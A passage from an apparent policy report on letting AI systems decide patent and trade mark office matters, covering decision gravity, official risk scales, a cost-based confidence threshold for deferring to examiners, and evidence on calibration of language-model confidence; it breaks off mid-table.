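Canada has a workable definition of the bottom of this scale. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets conditions for federal departments that fully or partly automate decisions. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the Directive covers systems that replace or assist human judgement, but not systems that only calculate or apply straightforward criteria from legislation. For example, it covers a program that sorts applications by complexity using machine-generated criteria, but not one that sorts them by the applicant's age and province.

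Even a very simple program involves judgement if officials wrote its rules from their own experience. For example, a hypothetical rule that refuses every extension request filed more than 60 days late is trivial to program. But if the statute contains no such limit, an official used judgement to choose it, and the program applies that judgement in every case.

Above this line, the best guide to how much judgement a decision needs is how far competent officials agree. If ten examiners who saw the same file separately would nearly all put garden parasols in class 18, the decision needs little judgement, however vague the law's wording. If they would split six to four on whether SOLFOLD is too close to SUNFOLD, that decision needs a lot. Such disagreement also makes an AI system harder to test, because the office has no certain answer to check it against. Choices such as whether to excuse a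 late filing are harder still, since they can depend on facts that have not come up in any earlier case.

An office should rank each step of a case separately, because the need for judgement can end partway through. In IP Australia's case study on extensions of time, it ends once an official has found the request allowable and nobody has objected.

### What makes an error grave

The size of the loss varies greatly, even within one type of decision. A company with thousands of patents may hardly notice losing one application, whereas a startup may need its first patent to raise money. IPWatchdog's *Why the USPTO Should Introduce an Automatic Allowance Option*, a guest article by John Powers, cites research by the economists Joan Farre-Mensa, Deepak Hegde and Alexander Ljungqvist. They found that startups that received a first patent were 47% more likely to raise venture capital in the following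 years than similar applicants that narrowly missed out, and 76% more likely to secure a loan. Because a patent has this value to its owner whether or not it was deserved, a wrongful grant can give a firm the same advantage.

Who bears the loss also matters. The applicant can argue its case, but some of the competitors harmed by a bad patent may not exist yet when the office decides. Customers who pay more because of the patent will probably never connect the price with an examiner's mistake.

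Some errors are easier to reverse than others. If an office wrongly refuses to register the trade mark SOLFOLD, the company can appeal. It can also file again and lose only its earlier filing date, provided nobody has applied for something similar in the meantime. An inventor often can't recover by filing again once the office has published her patent application, normally 18 months after filing. In Europe, that publication counts as prior art against any new application, and her rivals can now read how the lock works.

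The harm also depends on whether anyone notices the error. A refused applicant learns of the decision at once, but nobody is told that the search missed the tripod catalogue. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, assess the consequence of a wrong decision by its severity, its probability and the chance of detecting the error before it does harm. A patent office would do better to leave probability out of its gravity rating, because tests have to establish the system's error rate separately and including it in the rating would count it twice. Kandikatla and Radeljić also treat risk as depending on the decision a system is used for, so the same model could be low-risk when it assigns classes and high-risk when it refuses extensions.

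Finally, a single fault can affect many cases. Suppose the law goes by the date where the applicant is, but the system uses Canberra time. The system would give a request filed in Perth at eleven in the evening the next day's date, and would do the same to every other late-evening request from Western Australia. A tired official makes scattered mistakes, but this fault would affect the same group of people until somebody found it. The office could then rerun all the affected cases, an advantage over scattered human mistakes, but this would not help applicants who had already given up.

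It seems safer for an office to start from the loss to whoever is worst hit, and to raise the rating if the error would be hard to undo, hard to spot or likely to repeat. The office should not simply average these components, because an irreversible loss could then be rated as moderate if it was rare and easy to notice.

### Eight decisions on both scales

The ratings below are rough judgements for an ordinary case. They do not account for how many cases a fault might affect. That number depends on how the office uses the system, and it can raise the gravity of any decision in the table.

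| Decision | Judgement | Who loses if it is wrong | Can the office or a court undo it? | Who would notice? | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a registration certificate | None | The owner, slightly | Yes, easily | The owner | Low |
| Treat a patent as lapsed for an unpaid fee | None | The owner | Sometimes, within a time limit | The owner, if the notice arrives | High |
| Grant an extension of time | Some | Competitors who thought the right had ended | Sometimes | Competitors, if the office advertises the request | Low to medium |
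| Refuse an extension of time | Some | The applicant or owner | On appeal, if there is one | The applicant or owner | High if the right ends |
| Register SOLFOLD | A lot | The owner of SUNFOLD, and confused buyers | Yes, after an opposition or a later challenge | The owner of SUNFOLD, if it watches the register | Medium |
| Refuse SOLFOLD | A lot | The applicant | Yes, on appeal, or the applicant can refile | The applicant | Medium |
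| Grant the parasol patent | A lot | Competitors and customers | Yes, but slowly and expensively | Possibly nobody for years | High |
| Refuse the parasol patent | A lot | The applicant | On appeal, but refiling often fails after publication | The applicant | High |

The facts of a case can easily raise or lower a decision's rating. For example, refusing SOLFOLD is more serious if the company has already printed the packaging. Ranking prior art is not in the table because it is a step towards a decision, but it should normally get the same rating as the decision it contributes to.

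The difference between granting and refusing an extension is easy to miss, because both can come from the same power and a program may only have to detect that nobody has replied. IP Australia's list of candidates for automation included refusals as well as the unopposed grants in its case study. A program could refuse an extension, for example, if the applicant did not answer an official in time.

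However, silence means different things in the two cases. Under Australia's Designs Act, the Registrar must advertise a request for more than three months' extra time, so if nobody objects, anyone who might mind has at least had public notice. Before a refusal, the silence comes from a single applicant who is already having trouble with a deadline, and who may be ill, unable to afford a lawyer, or not receiving her post. A wrong grant may deprive a competitor of the chance to make a product it thought was free to copy, but the applicant may lose the right altogether if the program wrongly refuses her request.

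Some refusals are less serious than this. A party refused more time to file evidence in an opposition may lose only the chance to use that evidence. The office can allow for this by authorising grants and refusals separately, and by having the program check whether a refusal would end the right.

### Wrongful grants and wrongful refusals

In the United States, a refused patent applicant can appeal inside the office and then go to the Federal Circuit, a specialist court. People harmed by a wrongful grant have fewer options. *Machine Learning at the Patent Office* (Rai 2019) cites *Pregis v Kappos*, a 2012 Federal Circuit ruling that these people cannot use the general statute on administrative procedure to challenge the office's reasons for granting a patent. The paper concludes that in practice people are likely to challenge AI-enabled examination only where the office refuses an application.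 A company sued for infringement can still argue that the patent is invalid, but it needs clear and convincing evidence. If an office judged its AI system by the appeals it lost, it would therefore learn about wrongful refusals but hardly anything about wrongful grants.

Competitors can also ask the US office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel a patent, but this route may narrow. In October 2025 the office proposed changes to the board's rules. A year later, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (McDermott, 2026) reported that one supporter was still pressing the administration to finalize them. According to Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands*, the rules would place new limits on challenges, and a White House agency held dozens of meetings with groups on both sides. Meanwhile, IPWatchdog's *Posts in USPTO* records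 that the office's Director gave the board's judges back the decision on which challenges have enough merit to proceed, effective 16 November 2026. If the new limits take effect, wrongful grants will become harder to undo and therefore graver, even if examination itself stays the same.

Trade marks are a little different because a conflict with an earlier mark has an obvious victim. The owner of SUNFOLD has reason to watch for SOLFOLD and pay for an opposition. If the office wrongly registers FOLDING SHADE for parasols, every competitor loses a useful description, but each loses so little that perhaps none will act.

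Applicants naturally want offices to automate grants. In his June 2026 article, Powers proposes that the US office add an "automatic allowance option". US examiners often reject an application's broadest claim but state that a narrower one, which adds a feature, would be allowable if the applicant wrote it out in full. For the parasol, an examiner might reject a claim to any parasol with the sideways hinge but accept one that adds the spring lock. Under Powers's proposal, the applicant could accept the narrower claim from a drop-down menu. Software would then rewrite the claim and the office would automatically issue a notice of allowance, after which the applicant normally only has to pay a fee to get the patent. Powers estimates that rewriting the claim now costs $600 to $2,500 in professional fees and delays the notice by two weeks to three months. In a second part of the proposal, which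 he calls more speculative, examiners would suggest new claim wording that applicants could accept in the same way.

Despite the name, an examiner would still make the judgement. The remaining work is close to clerical, although readers of the article doubted it is always that simple. One pointed out that an application may still have unclear claims or faulty drawings after the examiner has found something allowable. Another objected that there is often more than one way to rewrite a claim. Powers replied that the applicant or attorney would review the text before the patent issued.

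That review would mostly catch errors that hurt the applicant. The applicant would complain if the software added an unnecessary limit, but would have much less reason to mention that it had left out the spring lock, because the patent would then cover more than the examiner had approved. So the proposal ranks low for judgement, but its errors could be as grave as any other wrongful grant. An office that adopted it should at least compare the rewritten claim with the one the examiner accepted.

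### One refusal on three official scales

Governments and offices use their own scales to rank AI systems by risk. To compare them, suppose an inventor who works alone misses a deadline because of a flood and asks for more time. An AI system refuses her request without any person deciding, and her patent application ends.

In Appendix A of its AI policy, the EPO (2025) sets out ten criteria for identifying high-risk AI:

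- the system's intended purpose
- how widely people use it
- the data it processes
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a human can override it
- any harm it has already caused
- how far harm could extend
- how much people depend on the outcome
- how weak their position is
- how easily someone can correct the outcome
- the likely benefits

The refusal looks serious on several of these because the system acts alone, the inventor cannot opt out, and the office may be unable to restore what she lost.

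But the EPO also has a list of high-risk areas, which covers biometrics, education, employment, benefits and disciplinary investigations. It leaves out patent search, examination and requests for more time. Systems that mark the qualifying examination for European patent attorneys or assess eligibility for a home loan are therefore on the list, while a system that ends an inventor's application is not. Systems outside the list still need a general risk assessment, but they do not have to meet the specific requirements for testing, logs and human oversight. The EPO's policy of reserving final decisions to people does not justify leaving patent work off the list, because the policy applies equally to marking examinations, and the EPO still listed those systems.

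The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that the Directive requires departments to complete. This requirement presumably covers the Canadian patent office, which belongs to a federal department. The questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth 169 points in total. The percentage scored puts the system in one of four levels, and the safeguards the Directive requires increase with the level. Questions about the effect on people, including their economic interests and how long the effect lasts, are worth up to 52 points, compared with up to 8 for the question about the type of decision.

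Even if the flood refusal scored the maximum on both, it would have only 60 points, or 36%, which falls in Level II, "moderate impact". To reach Level III it would need about 27 more points from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the data. Data questions are worth up to 55 points, more than those on impact, so a system that reads many personal records can rank above one that does more harm using a single form. Under the instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so an office that had never looked into what happens to refused applicants could get a lower score.

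The US federal test, set out in an April 2025 memorandum (M-25-21) from the White House Office of Management and Budget, classes AI as either high-impact or not. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, health and safety, and access to critical government services. The refusal rests entirely on the system's output and binds the inventor, so the system's classification probably depends on whether granting patents is a critical service. Either answer is arguable, because she cannot get a US patent anywhere else, but a patent is much less essential than housing or medical care.

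The same refusal is therefore unlisted at the EPO, probably Level II in Canada and arguable in the United States. A wrongful grant would be even harder to classify. The Canadian questionnaire can cover the economic interests of "entities or communities", but departments mainly have to gather information about the clients subject to the decision, who do not include competitors. These scales are useful as checklists, particularly the EPO's ten criteria, but a patent office still needs its own ranking.

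### Whether patent applicants need less protection

Rai gives some reason to rate patent examination as less grave, without treating a patent as only a commercial privilege. She contrasts examination with predictive policing and the scoring of criminal defendants, where critics worry about discrimination and about errors in deciding individual rights. She thinks most analysts would judge examination largely by its consequences. She adds that under US constitutional law a granted patent is property, which the state cannot take away without due process, but an application is not property. She accepts that the protection owed to people who apply for government benefits is unsettled.

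Rai makes this argument about using machine learning to search for prior art while an examiner still makes the decision. She uses it to show that the office does not have to explain its search algorithm fully. She does not argue that a system could safely refuse or grant patents by itself.

Even so, her argument fits some applicants better than others. A company with thousands of applications can tolerate a few wrongful refusals, but a sole inventor with one application cannot spread the risk. Discrimination is probably a smaller problem than in policing, but it could still occur. Files contain inventors' names and addresses, and a model trained on past decisions could learn to rely on them. It might also do worse with applications that inventors wrote themselves or translated from another language. An office can hide the names fairly easily, but the unusual drafting would remain in the text.

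Legal systems differ in where they draw the line between applications and granted rights. In *Anheuser-Busch v Portugal* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that the protection of property extended to an application to register a trade mark, although it found no violation in that case. In the United States, the line does not depend on how much judgement a decision requires. Ending a granted patent over an unpaid fee takes away property, while rejecting an application for obviousness does not, even though obviousness is far harder to judge correctly.

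An argument about individual rights hardly applies to competitors and customers, because they have no application to lose. But if examination should be judged by its consequences, the harm to them counts too. Rai herself cites an estimate by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman that doubling examiners' hours might cost as much as $660 million a year but would save more than it cost by reducing rounds of examination and litigation over granted patents. Her argument may justify fewer procedural protections for applicants when AI only searches, but it is no reason to treat errors in granting patents as less serious.

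## Setting the confidence each decision requires

After ranking its decisions by gravity, an office must decide how sure a system must be before it may act alone. A system that is right nine times in ten might be good enough to grant unopposed extensions of time, but it would be far too unreliable to revoke patents. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem, because they make findings on incomplete evidence and some wrong findings do far more damage than others.

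### Graver findings need stronger evidence

In an ordinary civil case, a court finds that something happened if the evidence makes it more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. This is much less demanding than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require. The classic Australian authority on serious allegations in civil cases is the High Court's *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw* (1938). A husband sought a divorce, alleging that his wife had committed adultery. His witnesses said the other man had confessed, but the wife and the other man both denied the adultery on oath. The trial judge thought the probabilities might favour the husband, but he did not know whom to believe and dismissed the petition. The High Court dismissed the husband's appeal.

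Dixon J explained that a civil court need only be reasonably satisfied, but that what is enough to satisfy it depends on how serious the allegation is, how unlikely it is and how grave the consequences of the finding would be. Evidence good enough to choose between two possible dates for an event may be far too weak to support a finding of serious wrongdoing. He denied that this created a third standard of proof between the civil and criminal ones. He also held that a court must actually believe the fact it finds, and cannot reach the finding by a "mere mechanical comparison of probabilities".

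A board of appeal at the EPO adopted a similar principle for patents in T 750/94, published as the European Patent Office's *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.4.1 dated 1 April 1997* (1998). The board said that the more serious the issue, the more convincing the evidence must be, and that the grounds for refusing or revoking a patent need proof "up to the hilt". Examiners had refused an AT&T application with a priority date of 13 October 1987 because of an article in a physics journal with 12 October printed on the cover. To show that a subscriber had received the journal before the 13th, they relied on an unsigned, handwritten note from the publisher giving 6 October as the posting date, and a postal estimate of four to seven days for delivery. AT&T produced three library copies, one received on 13 October and two on 15 October. The board thought it equally possible that a subscriber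 had or had not received the journal before the 13th, and held that this was not enough to refuse a patent. The European Patent Office's *Evaluation of evidence*, in its guidelines for examiners, repeats the board's principle.

The boards disagree about how to describe the standard of proof. According to the European Patent Office's *Abstract on EPC2000 Art 117 for the decision T1138/20 of 25.04.2023*, one board held that the only standard is that the deciding body must be convinced. Just Patent Law's *T 0733/23* (2025), a blog report, describes a later board agreeing. However, the European Patent Office's summary of case law, *Standard of proof*, and another decision reported by Just Patent Law (2025) both keep the balance of probabilities as the general rule. Both make an exception, mainly for oppositions in which only the opponent has access to the evidence, and require proof beyond reasonable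 doubt there. None of these formulations includes a percentage, so an office could not derive a confidence threshold from them.

These rules govern findings of fact, and applying them to an AI system's confidence is only an analogy. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely (an invented figure) that the tripod catalogue was public before the filing date. On the balance of probabilities, the right finding is that it was public. A system could be 99% confident that this is the right finding, in the sense that it decides such questions correctly 99% of the time. Many of an office's decisions, such as those on obviousness, are also evaluations rather than findings of fact, and a program cannot have the belief that Dixon J required.

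Another reason for an office to be careful about copying T 750/94 too closely is that the board was protecting applicants and owners from wrongful refusal and revocation, and did not discuss competitors harmed by a wrongful grant. An office that applied the rule unchanged to AI would require great confidence to refuse a patent and perhaps very little to grant one. The useful part of the analogy is the general idea that a decision-maker should be surer when a mistake would do more harm.

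### Working out a threshold

An office can quantify this idea by comparing the expected, or average, loss from letting the system decide a case with the expected loss from referring it to a person. Let *p* be the probability that the system decides the case correctly, and *C* the total loss to everyone harmed by a wrong decision. If the system decides, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*.

Referral costs *r*, which covers the examiner's time and the harm done by delay. The examiner can be wrong too. If examiners err in a share *e* of such cases, the expected cost of referring one is *r* + *eC*. The system should therefore decide when

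(1 − *p*)*C* ≤ *r* + *eC*,

which, after dividing by *C* and rearranging, becomes

*p* ≥ 1 − *e* − *r*/*C*.

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. It rises as errors become more serious, and falls as referral becomes more expensive or examiners make more mistakes.

The formula descends from Chow's reject rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow developed in 1957 and 1970 for machines that could decline to classify something. In Mozannar and Sontag's summary (*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, 2020), declining has a constant cost *c*, and the machine answers only if it is at least 1 − *c* confident. Setting *e* to zero in our formula gives the same rule, with *r*/*C* as the cost of declining. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that Chow's rule is the special case in which whoever takes over is always right. Mozannar and Sontag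 drop that assumption, so in their basic version the machine hands a case over when the human expert is at least as likely to be right. They also allow for an added cost of consulting the expert. The cost can vary from case to case (*Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, 2023), so an office does not need one threshold for all its work.

The table applies the formula to three decisions, with a referral cost of 100 each time. All the figures are invented.

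| Decision | Cost of an error | Threshold if examiners never err | Threshold if examiners err in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant an unopposed extension | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Accept a trade mark | 20,000 | 0.995 | 0.945 |
| Revoke a right | 500,000 | 0.9998 | 0.9498 |

If examiners never err, the confidence required of the AI system depends heavily on how serious a mistake would be. The office would accept a 1 in 20 chance of error for an extension, but only 1 in 5,000 for a revocation. If examiners err in 5% of cases, most of this difference disappears. A wrong revocation is 25 times as serious as a wrongly accepted mark, but revoking a mark requires less than half a percentage point more confidence than accepting one. The required confidence never exceeds 95%, however serious the decision, because a system that is right more often than that is more reliable than the examiner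 who would take over.

Once the office accounts for human error, the required confidence still rises with the gravity of the decision, but mainly because graver decisions justify better human review. Suppose a second examiner could check the first one's work for another 100, halving the error rate to 2.5%. The second check would reduce the expected cost of human mistakes by 12,500 in a revocation, but by only 50 in an extension, which is less than the check costs. The office should therefore pay for it in revocations but not in extensions. The threshold for revocations would then rise to 0.9746, because the system would be compared with two examiners instead of one.

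### Measuring how often people are wrong

The error rate in the formula is the examiners' rate on the cases the office would refer to them. The system is unsure about these cases, and many of them will be difficult for people too. If examiners get 3% of all trade mark applications wrong but 12% of the borderline ones (again invented figures), the formula should use 12%.

The human error rate can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper presents a system that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and sends the expert fewer cases when accuracy drops. It did better than methods that assume a constant human error rate,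 although the experts in the tests were simulated. A patent office would struggle to copy this, because it can't find out the same day whether a decision on obviousness was correct. It could at least check whether decisions made late in a shift are overturned more often on appeal.

The threshold falls when examiners do worse, which is somewhat perverse. Suppose an office cuts the time allowed for each trade mark file, and the examiners' error rate rises from 5% to 15%. The threshold for accepting a mark then falls from 0.945 to 0.845, so the office could justify automating more work by making its examiners less reliable. To avoid this, an office should estimate the error rate from examiners who have enough time and information to do the job properly. If its examiners normally lack either, the office should correct that before calculating the threshold.

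### When a confidence of 0.95 means 95%

The formula works only if *p* is a real probability. Most AI systems can attach a confidence score to each answer, but a system that reports 0.95 is not necessarily right 95% of the time. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of decisions that prove right. The next table shows two imaginary systems that each decided the same 1,000 requests for extensions of time.

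| Stated confidence | Number of decisions | System A: right | System B: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 161 (80.5%) | 138 (69%) |
| 0.90 | 300 | 269 (89.7%) | 240 (80%) |
| 0.99 | 500 | 495 (99%) | 460 (92%) |

System A is well calibrated and system B is overconfident. With a threshold of 0.95, the office would let either system decide the 500 requests in the bottom row. System A would get 1% of these wrong and system B would get 8% wrong. If each error costs 2,000, system B's errors would cost an average of 160 per request. Referring these requests to examiners would cost 100 each, which is cheaper if examiners never err.

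Researchers often condense such a table into one figure, the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, weighted by the number of decisions in each row. It is 0.002 for system A and 0.087 for system B. The office can correct system B's numbers by reading its 0.99 as 0.92, its 0.90 as 0.80, and so on. None of its decisions would then reach the threshold, so the office would refer them all.

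A system can have a low calibration error without its confidence being useful. A third system that was right in 80% of cases and reported 0.80 every time would be perfectly calibrated, but the office could not use its confidence to tell good decisions from bad ones. To set a threshold, an office also needs the system to report higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. Correcting the numbers, as with system B, does not fix a system that lacks this, because the correction leaves the cases in the same order.

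### Asking a language model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one, but the model generates that figure the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) explains that a model learns from its training how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are correct.

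A language model does calculate probabilities as it generates text, but they measure how likely each possible next word or part of a word is, not whether the decision is correct. Nearly all of a model's probability might favour refusing SOLFOLD and still be divided between "refuse" and "reject". A model might also give the words of a stock sentence from a refusal letter a probability near 1 even though it has compared the wrong marks.

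The larger models' stated confidence carries some information. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading passages and logic problems from the American law school admission test. The models were right more often when they reported higher confidence, but on average they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

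The models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, which matters more for an office than the average. Michael and colleagues also asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. They compared the answers with official life tables, and made the task harder by narrowing the margin within which a guess counted as right. With the narrowest margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, when the true probability of being right was 9.6%. If the same thing happens in examination, a model will be far too confident about obviousness and not confident enough about the class for garden parasols, so the office would refer its easy cases to human examiners and automate some of its hardest.

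These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning models among them were much better calibrated on the life-table task than the chat models. But more capable models have not reliably been better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 frontier models for their confidence and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, the study's baseline. Several models did worse despite reasonable accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

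A more extreme result comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, and it settled 10.3%. Settling even a tenth of such problems is impressive, and the model tended to give higher estimates to the ones it solved, but its estimates were far too high.

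Part of the gap probably comes from the way the model selected the problems. A forecaster who keeps only the problems that look promising will keep too many of those they overrated. A confidence threshold would have the same effect at an office, because the high-confidence files would include many on which the system was overconfident. The office therefore needs to check calibration among the files above the threshold, since good calibration across all files could hide overconfidence there.

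None of these tests used patent or trade mark files, and a system might do better or worse on those. The results still give an office good reason to test a system's stated confidence before using it in the formula. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) similarly presents a mathematical model of delegation that separates the confidence a system reports from its record of reliability. He argues that an organisation's trust should depend mainly on external validation. His evidence comes from simulations and historical market data.

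### Building a better confidence score

Developers can train a separate scorer to predict whether a model's answers are right, instead of asking the model itself. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared the two approaches on a small model with 2 billion parameters, with the aim of automating confident answers and sending the rest to people. Almost all the questions required finding an answer in a given passage, and a program graded the results against reference answers. About 81% of the 10,705 answers in the final comparison were correct.

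The best scorer converted the model's internal state at the end of each answer into a probability. With a cut-off of 0.5, it accepted a little under two-thirds of all answers, including 76% of the correct ones, and 95% of the answers it accepted were correct. Nearly every answer passed the same cut-off when the model's own written confidence figures were used instead, so only 82% of the accepted answers were correct. The model used just eight different confidence values, which left few places to set a threshold.

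By the usual measure, though, the model's own figures were much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.07 against 0.22 for the trained scorer. Like the imaginary system that always reports 0.80, they stayed close to the overall success rate and hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The trained scorer's numbers were too far from the true percentages, but it was much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and an office could correct the numbers afterwards. If a supplier offers only a low calibration error as proof that its system refers the right cases, the office should ask how many errors remain above the threshold and how many cases the system would refer.

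Suppliers of closed models usually do not give the access needed to read a model's internal state. For these models, Alves and Vermeersch trained scorers on the text of the passage, question and answer alone. These scorers did worse than the best scorer but better than asking the model. On 164 questions that the model had to answer from its own knowledge, however, the best scorer did no better than a second request asking the model to grade its answer. The trained scorers also carried over only modestly to new kinds of questions, so a scorer trained on trade mark comparisons should not be expected to work on obviousness, or perhaps even on another country's trade marks.

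### What happens when uncertain cases go to people

*Sem-Detect* (2026) measures how much work a confidence threshold leaves for people. Its system classifies academic peer reviews as written by a person, written by AI or polished by AI. Because a false accusation can do serious harm, the system can flag uncertain reviews for a manual check. With a threshold of 0.80, it classified 79% of the reviews automatically and left 21% for people to check. Of the automatic classifications, 94.7% were right.

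That 94.7% is just above the invented threshold of 0.945 for accepting a trade mark, but it doesn't show that the system passes, because it is an average and the formula applies to each case separately. The average combines cases on which the system reported 0.99 confidence with cases on which it reported 0.81, so the easy cases offset the weak ones. If the system is well calibrated, nearly one in five of its decisions at 0.81 will be wrong, and the office would do better to refer them.

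A strict threshold can instead send too many cases to people. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) reports on a system that inspects industrial surfaces for defects. With a confidence threshold of 0.90, the system sent 237 of the 270 test images (87.78%) to people. It got the other 33 right, but with so few cases its true accuracy on them could plausibly be as low as 89.43%. An office with similar results would save little work and still not know whether the system was at least 95% accurate on the cases it decided.

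Referral can also improve decisions. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in radiology in which AI cleared scans that it confidently judged normal and left the rest to the usual process. Compared with radiologists working unaided, this raised sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0%. Usually one improves at the expense of the other, but both could improve here because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. An office might benefit less if its system was trained only on its own examiners' decisions.

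The AI acted alone only when the scan looked normal, which is a useful model for offices. A program could grant an extension when it has high confidence that the request meets the conditions, and refer every other request to a person. The office would then need reliable confidence figures only for grants, and only a person could wrongly refuse a request. But this suits extensions better than patents, because wrongly granting a patent is also serious.

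Some designs add another step before human review. The legal system described in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) starts with a program that needs little computing power for every case, passes the uncertain ones to a language model, and sends a case to a person only if it is still uncertain. In that system, as in the threshold formula, human review carries its own risk. For an office, the extra step could save examiners' time, but the language model would need its own calibration on the cases that reach it, since the first program would already have taken the easy ones.

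### What a single number leaves out

To use the formula, an office must express the harm to different people as a single number. That number doesn't show who is harmed, so an office could end up accepting many small harms to competitors in return for faster service to applicants.

This is a good reason not to let the formula decide everything, but the office does not have to combine all the harms. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes considering only thresholds that keep the error rate for every group below a fixed limit, then choosing the one with the lowest total cost, including reviewers' errors and time. The proposal is theoretical and concerns automated reading of financial documents, but it suits an office well. An office could cap wrongful refusals of applicants without a lawyer at 1% and wrongful registrations at 2% (invented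 limits), and reject any threshold that breaches either cap, however much money it saves. If no threshold satisfies all the limits, the system does not qualify to decide alone. The office must not relax a limit after seeing the test results.

The estimate of what an error costs does not need to be very precise either. In the earlier example with 5% human error, any cost between 20,000 and 500,000 gives a threshold between 0.945 and 0.95. An office that cannot agree on the cost of a wrongful revocation can therefore still set a fairly stable threshold, provided it has a good estimate of how often its examiners are wrong. The cost estimate matters more for decisions where errors cost little. Doubling the cost of a wrongly granted extension from 2,000 to 4,000 raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.925.

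Recurring errors are a more serious difficulty because an office estimates the chance of error from groups of cases, and a fault can concentrate all the errors in a small part of a group. If the office knew the true chance of error in every case, a hundred related mistakes would do no more harm on average than a hundred unrelated ones, provided each did the same harm. Suppose a system decides 10,000 trade mark applications and gets 100 wrong, and all 100 are among 200 marks that contain a Spanish word. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but for those 200 marks it is right only half the time. Its confidence could still be 0.99 for each of them if it has not learned that the Spanish meaning matters.

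Jia and colleagues describe AI tools for prostate cancer screening that missed particular variants of the disease. They recommend sending known types of difficult case to people regardless of the system's confidence. An office could do the same with marks in foreign languages or patent applications that inventors wrote themselves. This only works for weaknesses that somebody has found, so a high confidence threshold cannot replace a search for groups of cases that the system handles badly. Concentrated errors can also do more harm than scattered ones, for instance if hundreds of wrongly refused applicants all appeal at once and the hearings take years.

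The hardest objection is that the formula requires the probability that a decision is right, but some discretionary decisions have no single right answer. For example, the law may allow an official to grant two months, four months or nothing. The EPO's boards, like courts, review a true choice only for certain errors, as T 1138/20 confirms. An office could therefore count such a decision as right if it would survive that review.

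A system could pass this test easily and still treat people unfairly. If granting and refusing are both lawful, it could grant one late filer's request and refuse another's on nearly identical facts, and both decisions would count as right. An office would also have to measure whether the system treats similar cases the same way, for example by changing irrelevant details in a request and checking that the outcome stays the same.

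A different problem arises with evaluations on which examiners disagree, because the formula would let the system decide the most contested cases in the office. Suppose ten examiners split six to four on SOLFOLD, as in the earlier example, and the office takes the majority view as the right one. A single examiner would then be wrong 40% of the time. With the earlier costs for a trade mark, the threshold falls to 0.595, so a system with a confidence of 0.60 would be allowed to decide. The arithmetic is correct, because sending so close a case to one examiner does little to improve the result. A panel of three examiners would help somewhat, since its majority view would be right more often than a single member's, and the parties could at least argue their case before people who might change their minds.

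Jia and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in medicine. They criticise earlier systems that relied on confidence alone, because some decisions are critical enough to need a person even when the AI's confidence is high. They would also consider the type of task, the context and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the people. An office could likewise use the formula to set the minimum confidence a system needs before it can decide a case, while still referring some cases to a person even when the system meets that minimum, such as a late filing with an unusual excuse or a dispute on which experienced examiners disagree.

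## Testing the system on the task it will do

To use the threshold formula, an office has to know how often its examiners are wrong and how often the system is. It can't take the system's figure from a supplier, because the same product can do well in one test and badly in another. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector* (Katyal and Kesari, 2020) describes a 2013 study of NameCheck, a tool that searches for earlier trade marks resembling a proposed name. In that study, which covered about 30,000 trade mark conflicts, the tool's recall (the share of conflicting marks that it found) was about 95%, and its precision (the share of its results that were conflicting marks) was about 80%. When Katyal and Kesari tested NameCheck on 115 names, its recall was 69% and its precision 6%.

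The tool may have changed in between, but the results also depend on how a correct answer is defined. Katyal and Kesari counted a result as correct only if a US examiner had cited that mark when refusing the name. They counted an equally dangerous mark as a false alarm if the examiner had not cited it.

### Why a system has no general error rate

Even when the standard for a correct decision stays the same, a system's error rate depends on the applications it receives. Suppose, with invented figures, that two offices install a system that wrongly refuses 2% of the trade marks it should accept and wrongly accepts 10% of those it should refuse.

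| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
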